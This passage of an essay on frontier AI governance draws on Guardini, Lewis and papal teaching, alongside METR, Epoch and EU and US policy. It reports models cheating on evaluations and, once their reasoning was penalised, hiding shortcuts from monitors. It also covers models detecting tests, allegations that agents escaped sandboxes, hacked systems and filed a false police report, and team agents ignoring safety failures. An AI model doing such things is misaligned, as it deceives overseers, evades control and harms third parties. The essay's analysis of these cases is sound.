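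The philosopher John Harris replies in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral improvement must consist largely of better thinking. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* adds that what matters is whether people can change a moral disposition, not where it came from. The scientists at Asilomar had the same Stone Age brains as everyone else. They did well because the right people met in time and had rules they could agree on.

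Guardini would have found the proposal alarming. Someone has to decide which feelings count as moral and who receives the treatment, and *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* describes a debate about making it compulsory. A government able to alter its citizens' consciences would hold one of the most dangerous powers yet, and its officials would need to be good before they used it. Jonas warned in 1973 that controlling behaviour with drugs or electrodes would turn responsible people into programmed systems. Persson and Savulescu answer that an enhanced person would act for the same reasons as a virtuous person today and would be no less free. That may be true of someone who chose the treatment, but it doesn't explain who could be trusted to give it to everyone else.

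### Ord's institutions and Guardini's training

Ord compares humanity to a sixteen-year-old, just old enough to get into serious trouble, much as Guardini had called technology adolescent. But Ord says his book is not a morality tale about hubris. He wants foresight and institutions, because people usually learn to manage a danger by trial and error, and they can't learn from an error that ends human history. He also ranks the dangers. He puts the chance of losing humanity's long-term future this century at about one in six, and the part due to nuclear war at only about one in a thousand. These numbers are largely judgment, but governments can use them when debating where to spend money, and Guardini and the popes offer nothing comparable.

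The Catholic critics do give a fuller account of the person who makes the decision than Ord or Anders. Ord explains why Arkhipov mattered, but not how a navy might produce more officers like him. Guardini at least tried to explain how such people are formed, with his advice on self-denial, contemplation and obedience. The Church also has schools, parishes and religious orders in which people can practise these disciplines from childhood, while a reader of Anders is only told to think of the atom on waking up. But Ord has pledged to give away at least a tenth of everything he earns, which is asceticism by most definitions, and has founded a society for others willing to do the same.

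Catholics also have an answer to the problem that stopped Jonas. If people hold the earth on loan from God, they must answer to him for it even when every living voter approves of what they do and the people harmed have not been born. An atheist cannot use that answer, but can still hold that future people matter as much as present ones, which is roughly what Ord does. Christian rulers have not been reliably careful despite believing that they must answer to God, as the long papal delay over slavery shows. And no one could have learned from either belief that CFCs damage the ozone layer.

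## Is frontier AI advancing faster than the means of governing it?

Frontier AI is improving faster than lawmakers and safety researchers are responding to it, at least on tasks where a computer can check the result. This is easier to show than it was for nuclear weapons or CFCs, because several research groups regularly measure what AI models can do, and the dates of laws are public. But the tests cover some abilities much better than others, and they have started to become too easy for the best models.

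### Longer tasks

The best-known measurement comes from METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the model's results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls this length the model's time horizon.

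A model's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish sooner. A model with that horizon can't do everything an employee does in two hours, because the people METR timed were new to each project and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

METR introduced the measure in 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes. The longest horizon of any model had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements using longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, some twenty times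 o3's horizon, and the length is doubling every 3.6 months.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

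Doublings in AI time horizons also do not represent equal amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from three-minute to thirty-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from thirty-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The tests can also fail altogether. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that when METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some of the tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, about 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Only five of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, so it had few tasks long enough to test a strong model. A regulator who wanted to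 restrict models above a certain horizon would not have known whether the restriction applied to this one.

### The capability index and the choice of experiments

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into a single index. It reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before they answer. Models without this training have gained only 6 points a year. The points have no everyday meaning, but the change of pace is large, and Epoch AI found a similar acceleration on several other measures. It also warned that the acceleration may be less general than it appears. Developers can train a model by rewarding right answers, which works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them, but less well elsewhere.

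In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models decide what experiment to run next, a task that depends more on judgment. They wrote eight research problems of the kind AI companies work on, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test described experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every trial, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. They also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

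The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to do equally well. The test had only eight problems, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.4. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

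The quality of the final results has grown much more slowly. Judged only by the quality of each model's best solution, regardless of computing time, the doubling time is 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration since 2023. Models have mostly become quicker at reaching good solutions. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model search 540 of the solutions and about 1,600 other experiments for any component without precedent in the published literature, and it found none. The human experts' solutions contained none either, which weakens the finding as evidence against the models.

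The experts were better at knowing when to distrust a result. The strongest of them began by measuring how much scores varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient, although four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. In every trial, a person had chosen the problem beforehand.

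### Where the models still do badly

Other researchers have tested whether models can choose research problems. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared new models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The models designed better studies but mostly failed to ask better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models read the scientific literature up to 2025 and propose further research, then compared more than 90,000 proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The models often picked the right general direction but did much worse on the concrete approach. This test penalises good ideas that nobody pursued, so it probably understates the models' ability somewhat.

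METR's November update found the same weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI tested six models on its own employees' work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task, including the two that score highest on Epoch's index. Human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65 per cent against that standard, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which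 is a serious fault in models that might one day review other models.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the popular trends are badly misleading. Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI in their own research to estimate the length of the real tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. For September 2026, the estimate is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, while extrapolating from test scores gives almost 27 hours. Part of the gap may be due to impossible requests, which occur in real work but which testers leave out of benchmarks. The gap is still far too large to ignore, and Naam finds that it is growing.

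These limits mean the power is growing more slowly than the most dramatic charts suggest, but they do not make it easy to govern. A model that can search a hospital's software for security flaws may be dangerous to the hospital even if it would be bad at leading research.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

If AI models do more of the work of improving AI, their capabilities could grow faster each year while parliaments keep their usual pace. Evidence from inside AI companies is therefore important, but it is mixed.

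In autumn 2026, Anthropic let METR examine internal data normally closed to outsiders. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports the main measurement, a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives METR's broader estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that this surprised many people, including METR's own team and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

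Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next twelve months but admitted that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

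Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own work the same month. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company saw no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model had scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and changes in how it organised the work. In an interview reported by The News International at the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

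Google's two statements may refer to different models or different months, and Anthropic may be ahead. Both companies also have an interest in how the public sees their progress. The safest conclusion is that AI is speeding up research in at least one leading company, though outsiders do not know precisely by how much.

### What governments have done

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted uses of AI by risk and contained no rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, and legislators had to add a chapter on such models while negotiating the rest. The law entered into force in August 2024, but its bans on a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, did not apply until February 2025. Companies that make general-purpose models had to follow the Act's rules for them from August 2025, but the Commission could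 not fine them for violations until August 2026.

Most of the rules on high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and judging who may receive public benefits, were also due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and lifts. Industry had lobbied for a delay, but the Commission also proposed it partly because the technical standards companies would need in order to comply were unfinished.

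The United States acted much faster, though with far less law. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

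These events show that a government can stop a frontier model within days, but they are less encouraging as an example of good government. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, so the public could not tell what officials were looking for or whether they were competent to find it. Leo XIV asked for institutions as well as safeguards, and officials working under unpublished criteria provide safeguards at most.

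California has shown that a legislature can regulate frontier AI fairly quickly and openly. A state senator introduced a bill in January 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It is much narrower than the European law, which is partly why it was faster.

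### What the safety assessors found

The *International AI Safety Report* tries to give governments a shared account of the evidence. More than a hundred experts contribute to it, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The second edition, published in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for better evidence may act too late. It also reports that some models can detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

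The International AI Safety Report published two shorter updates between its first and second editions because the field was changing too quickly for an annual report. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold between yearly editions.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks independent experts to grade AI companies on safety. In its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade of the eight companies, a C+. No company received better than a D for its plans to prevent the loss of control over very powerful systems. The institute chose the criteria and is hardly neutral, but bias alone is unlikely to explain the low grades, since several of these companies say publicly that they do not yet know how to control such systems.

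Governance has progressed too. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, and few had any such document three years earlier. METR's investigation of Anthropic was also a new kind of inspection. METR argues in its June 2026 progress report that examining a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than the usual practice of testing one model when it goes on sale. It is right, because a company may use a model internally for months before the public hears of it.

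### Counting the doublings

One can estimate how much AI can change while a government makes a law by dividing the months between the law's proposal and its application by the months AI takes to double the length of the tasks it can finish. The slower rate in the table is METR's estimate for 2019 to 2025, and the faster one is its latest estimate.

| Law | Months | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 3.6 months each |
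|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for makers of general-purpose models, April 2021 to August 2025 | 51 | 7.3 | 14.2 |
| EU high-risk rules on the original date, April 2021 to August 2026 | 63 | 9.0 | 17.5 |
| EU high-risk rules on the later date the Commission proposed, April 2021 to December 2027 | 79 | 11.3 | 21.9 |
| California's frontier AI law, January 2025 to January 2026 | 12 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

After 7.3 doublings, the length is about 160 times what it was. GPT-5 provides a rough check. OpenAI released it in the same week of August 2025 that the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, and METR put its horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes. Dividing by 160 gives a little under a minute for the models of April 2021, which is believable, since they could do little more than complete a short piece of text or code. The faster rate would give less than half a second, so it clearly did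 not hold over those years, and the right-hand column does not describe what happened while the EU was debating its law.

It is more informative about a law that a government proposes now. Suppose the legislature again takes 51 months, and that models can do a week's work when it starts. By the time the law applied, models could do tasks of about three working years at the slower rate of progress, or nearly four centuries at the faster rate. The last figure isn't credible, since no trend of this kind has ever lasted so long, but a legislature can't plan on the trend stopping.

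The postponement of the high-risk rules is the most useful case because it is short enough that the present rate could plausibly hold throughout. Over the sixteen extra months, the length of tasks AI can finish would double 2.3 times at the slower rate, making it five times as long before the rules applied, or 4.4 times at the faster rate, making it about twenty times as long.

The count still doesn't account for laws that are written to adapt. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than a certain amount of computation, and the Commission can change that amount without a new law. Old laws can cover new technology too. Fraud is a crime whether a person writes the deceptive letters or has a model write them. Fithian's analysis also implies that a doubling of task length does not mean that the danger has doubled.

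The calculation cannot measure conscience. The figure of 51 months would be the same whether members of the European Parliament had spent them listening carefully to objections or hoping the problem would go away. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic within a few days, but that does not make its officials more conscientious than the people who drafted the AI Act. If Benedict XVI was right that each generation has to make its moral decisions afresh, there may be no doublings of conscience to count.

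### Can AI help to govern AI?

Safety researchers, like legislators, have to keep pace with AI, and one of their most useful methods has turned out to be fragile. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people or other programs can read it for signs of misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, which would have looked like a success to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

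A model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning can learn to leave out its mistakes, just as staff might stop recording theirs if a manager punished them for it. Google cited the episode as a reason not to penalise its models' reasoning, and it deserves some credit for publishing it. But Google had made the error by accident, and another company could make the same one without noticing, or notice and not disclose it.

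Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

If such methods also work on frontier models, the means of governing AI could grow along with AI. Guardini did not consider this possibility. He wrote about machines that increased people's power but did not supply the restraint, which had to come from elsewhere. If some of the safeguards came from the machines, that would be a significant exception to his account.

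The exception is limited so far. The agents worked on failures that people had already identified and learned to measure, so they had a clear target, as they do in programming and mathematics. Deciding which failures matter is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on 92 pairs of proposals for safety research, asking which was better in each pair. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent, and people reach an estimated 77. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored close to chance and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it, although models had improved a great deal in other ways since August.

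AI models designed useless tests for METR, which is discouraging for the same reason, since people need good tests to govern AI. For now, AI can do much of the work in safety research once a competent person has chosen the question. This makes competent people more productive, but it also makes the choice of question more important. Those who choose need the practical judgment that Guardini thought modern people had never learned.

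### Have speed and threshold been shown?

Leo's version of the claim about speed, that norms, safeguards and institutions fall behind, holds for AI. On work that a computer can check, the length of task that AI can finish has doubled several times during the passage of a single major law, and the doubling time has roughly halved since 2025. The claim is weaker for work that requires judgment. In Jaffe and Sherburn's study, the quality of solutions doubled only every 14.6 months, which is longer than California took to pass its law and put it into effect. The gap is also not inevitable, because part of it comes from things governments could change, such as how many people they employ to write technical standards.

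The threshold claim, that some powers require more care than people have, is harder to settle. METR warned in its June progress report that within months it would become substantially more plausible for AI systems to run without their developer's permission and be robust enough to be hard to remove. Mowshowitz also quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, who concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the line its safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". A company draws such a line to mark where it will need stronger precautions, so crossing it does not prove that the precautions are inadequate, but it does suggest that the company's staff expected to need more time.

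So far, however, people have been able to correct their mistakes with AI. Google found its training error, METR noticed the cheating, and the American government took two models off the market and let them return three weeks later. A nuclear war would allow no such correction. The evidence therefore does not show that AI has passed the threshold as nuclear weapons have, though it may do so soon. Tests may not reveal in time that it has, because METR could not estimate within a factor of twenty how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete.

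## Who holds the power of frontier AI, and who answers for it?

Most people have no control over a frontier AI model beyond what they type into it. Guardini wrote that "man" had gained power without learning to use it well, as though humanity were a single person, so his diagnosis leaves out who decides how the power is used. Tests of how long a task a model can finish also do not show who decides what it works on.

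### Lewis on whose power it is

C. S. Lewis, an Oxford literary scholar and Anglican writer, had objected to this way of talking seven years before *The End of the Modern World*. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he asks in what sense the aeroplane, the wireless and the contraceptive have given "man" power over nature. Buying a plane ticket doesn't make someone powerful, any more than hiring a porter makes them strong, because the seller can refuse. The aeroplane and the wireless also make people targets of bombs and propaganda. Contraceptives let the living decide which future people will exist. Lewis concludes that power over nature is "a power exercised by some men over other men with Nature as its instrument".

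Lewis says the power he describes would remain even if the people holding it were more virtuous. A perfectly honest airline still decides who flies, and if a government took it over, the government would decide. This is awkward for Guardini, whose main remedy was to make people more virtuous, because even a saint running an AI company would have power over millions of people who never chose him.

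Every generation shapes the next through education, but Lewis then imagines one that can use eugenics and psychology to give its descendants whatever minds it likes. In practice a small group, whom he calls the Conditioners, would do this. Earlier teachers had passed on a morality that they believed bound them too. Lewis calls this morality the *Tao*, and finds it in Confucius as well as in Greek, Jewish and Christian teaching. The Conditioners would decide what kind of conscience to produce in others, so they could not consult conscience in deciding. Lewis thinks they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

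That last step is the weakest. Plenty of people believe that evolution gave them their love for their children, and they still look after their children. But Lewis's point about who holds power is hard to deny, and it fits AI rather well. Anthropic has written what it calls a constitution, which describes the values its Claude models should have, and people ask those models for advice. The staff who write it are hardly Conditioners, since they draw on moral ideas they inherited and anyone can use a different model. Still, they influence what many strangers hear about right and wrong, which is why Leo XIV wants people to debate such values in public.

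Guardini knew that power was unevenly spread. In the extract from *Die Macht* that Oasis prints, he says the most telling example of power without ethical direction is "the anonymous business corporation". But the word "man" obscures how many people hold the power. The conscience of the average person would matter most if everyone shared it, but if a few hundred people hold it, their consciences matter far more, and so does whether anyone else can stop them. Steven Pinker's evidence that ordinary people have become less violent would then be little comfort.

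In paragraph 104 of *Laudato si'*, Francis makes nearly the same correction as Lewis when he notes that the new powers belong mainly to those with knowledge and money. In the next paragraph, however, he quotes Guardini and returns to "we" and "our ever-increasing power". The two paragraphs are compatible. Everyone may lack the training to use power well, but the few who hold the power need that training more urgently.

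In paragraphs 5, 95 and 108 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo applies the question to AI and to private control of computing power, data and models. Computing power is the easiest of the three to measure.

### Who owns the computers

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the beginning of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds about a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022.

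The owners of AI chips are often not the companies that develop the models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, and its *AI Chip Owners* describes where they get it. The table gives the amounts in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI processor.

| Developer | Estimated computing power (H100 chips) | Plausible range | Main source |
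|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rents from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Owns most of it |

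OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Anthropic rents much of it from Google, which sells a competing model. Google could presumably do Anthropic a great deal of damage. The power to build frontier AI therefore belongs to a small group of companies that both compete with and depend on one another, and it would be hard to name one person who holds it.

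Epoch AI finds that the top laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, so these figures do not mean that a few laboratories use nearly all of it. Google and Meta, for example, use a lot of theirs to choose advertisements and recommend videos. The top laboratories' share may become much larger within a few years. The estimates also rely on company disclosures and analysts' reports, and they leave out chips smuggled into China.

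Joining the group of frontier AI developers has become very expensive. Morales (2026), in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, reports that the largest technology companies expect to spend another $745 billion in 2026. No university or charity can spend that much, and few governments would.

Control of models is somewhat looser. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) of some of their models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them. This spreads the power to use AI more widely than the power to develop its next generation. It also makes responsibility harder to trace, because someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards without telling anyone. Leo has good reason to worry about a few owners controlling AI, but people at least know who those owners are. Wider distribution would make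 it harder for any one company to dominate, but it would not make the new holders of that power more responsible.

### Can an AI agent hold power?

So far the holders of power have all been people and companies, but AI models increasingly work as agents, which choose most of the steps in a long task themselves. In November 2026, four American nonprofits sued the leading AI companies. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed on their behalf, alleges that in July hundreds of agents got out of protected environments at OpenAI, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later. It also alleges that agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

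Guardini's definition of power requires awareness and a will. An agent that hacks a platform changes things, and it keeps track of a goal and tries another way when one fails, which looks like a limited kind of will. It is much less clear whether the agent is aware of anything. Guardini would almost certainly have denied that a machine has the spirit he thought power required. But the agent's effects would be the same either way, so someone who accepts his definition still has to say whose power produced them.

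The simplest answer is that an agent is a tool and the people who use it must answer for it. *The question of technology as power in Romano Guardini* quotes Guardini's remark that, despite all automation, human beings themselves must do the essential work of ordering their existence. Courts have tended to agree. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay.

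Responsibility was easy to assign in the Air Canada case because the company had put the chatbot on its own website to talk to its own customers. OpenAI's agents, if the complaint is right, did something no one had asked for, in a place they were not supposed to reach. It is still reasonable to say that OpenAI must answer for them, but its staff directed something else and failed to prevent the hacking, rather than directing it as a sailor directs a boat.

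A more worrying answer is that the agents acted and nobody answers for them, which would be the anonymous power Guardini feared. Agents may even make it more anonymous. In the bureaucracy he described, every step passed through a clerk or an engineer who might have objected, as Vasili Arkhipov did on the submarine B-59. Hundreds of agents can work overnight without a person seeing any of the steps. A well-trained model may refuse to do something wrong, but that safeguard depends on how well the company trained it. Guardini would reply that somebody is still answerable, but that does not tell an Australian official whom to call.

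Some philosophers think that AI systems might one day answer for themselves. Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), compares them with corporations, which also pursue goals and which courts hold responsible even though they have no body or feelings. Leo rules out such responsibility for AI in paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, because he thinks these systems have no conscience. Even if they might have one, holding them responsible would be difficult in practice. Unlike a corporation, an AI agent has no money to pay a fine and no directors who can lose their jobs, and its developer can delete it or run a thousand copies.

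The European Parliament considered a legal version of this idea in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to look into making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter, and the Commission never proposed it. The danger was that manufacturers would use the robot's liability to escape their own. If an AI system ever becomes able to answer for what it does, it should be held responsible in addition to everyone who already is. Its developers would still have more to answer for than the parents of an adult criminal, because they design the system, sell its services and can switch it off.

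### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that people can be responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. The manufacturer or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets these conditions. But a learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so the manufacturer cannot predict what it will do and the operator cannot fully control it. Matthias concludes that blaming either would be unjust, and that people must give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what the machines do.

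Matthias describes a case that differs from the anonymous power in Guardini's books. When a chemical plant poisons a river, many people each know a little, and together they could have known enough. In Matthias's case, nobody could have known, even with a perfect conscience and plenty of time. If developers only partly understand their models, as Leo admits, such cases are more likely.

Matthias's critics mostly deny that unpredictability excuses anyone. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), points out that people usually supervise these machines and can stop or update them, and he holds those people responsible. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), says that people can hold one another responsible by asking for an explanation or demanding a change, as well as by assigning blame, and that they can still do all of this when a machine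 learns.

The critics are right about most cases. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a town cannot predict which street it will go down, but he knows it is dangerous. A company that releases an agent it cannot predict has likewise chosen to take a risk and has to answer for it. Nyholm's argument is weaker when nobody is watching the agent, and OpenAI allegedly wasn't watching for several days. Matthias is also partly right. A developer who took every reasonable precaution may be no more to blame for a freak accident than a careful driver whose brakes fail. The developer can still owe the victim an explanation and compensation, and should withdraw the agent until somebody understands what went wrong.

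In paragraphs 103 and 105 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo demands accountability at each stage. This is a sensible reply to Matthias, because people can decide who will answer before anyone knows what will go wrong. Since 2016, British banking regulators have similarly required banks to name a senior manager for each main area of business, so that the regulators know whom to question after a failure.

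Holding someone accountable for each stage can still leave the whole system unchecked, though. Suppose a laboratory answers for training a model, a cloud company for running it, a software firm for building a product on it and a hospital for using the product. Each may do its part properly while nobody checks whether the combined system is safe for patients. An experiment with AI agents produced a very similar problem.

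### A team in which nobody checked

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which simulated intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They learned from the records of 400 patients, and the researchers tested the program on another 100, of whom 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a patient with untreated sepsis would die.

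The researchers told the agents to catch at least 95 per cent of the sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The agents could not do both, because even a program that treated 27 of the sepsis patients and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445. They had to choose between safety and money, and the researchers used a single agent's choice as the standard for the teams.

On each team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs caught sepsis about 59 percentage points less often than the single agent's, missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

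To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another AI model read the records of each run. Teams tested the complete program on real records less often, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When an agent in a team found the problem, it was also less likely to fix it. Some agents treated it as another agent's job, explained it away or ignored it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between single agents and teams. Each programmer had done what the manager asked, and following instructions closely is usually a virtue in an AI model.

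Several obvious remedies did not reliably work. The researchers had agents review one another's work, with and without instructions to look for safety problems, and gave them a group chat, which helped only some of the models. They also told every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, but this did not close the gap on the sepsis task either.

Naming one programmer as safety lead worked much better. The lead was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. Across the models, this raised the share of sepsis cases that teams caught by about 26 points, mostly because teams with a lead tested and fixed more, though it was less dependable with two of the models. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. That raised the share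 by about 32 points. The document alone hardly affected how often agents tested, but it seems to have made them more cautious in their own parts of the program.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. The AI model that read the records had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation. In a second task, building a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview's teams were only 3 points worse than the single agent. On that task, failures to test and fix explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models. All five were Claude models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

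The experiment cannot show why people behave as they do, even if these agents resemble a small version of Guardini's bureaucracy. The agents had no salaries to lose and could not get tired or frightened. They had also learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may have been imitating how people in teams behave. Evidence about people has to come from studies of people, such as a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else could hear it, 85 per cent sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. Many of those who did nothing were visibly upset, so they had not stopped caring.

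The agents show that a group can fail in the way Guardini described without any defect of character in its members, since all nine ran on the same model that did well alone. They also show that telling everyone to be responsible may achieve little. The safety lead had a duty to look at the whole program and the authority to change it. Guardini wanted people who could see the whole and feel responsible for it, but he wrote much less about giving them authority. A hospital that used such a team would still need a person to answer for it, because a grieving family could not hold an agent to account, even if researchers had made it check the program.

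### Anthropic against the Pentagon

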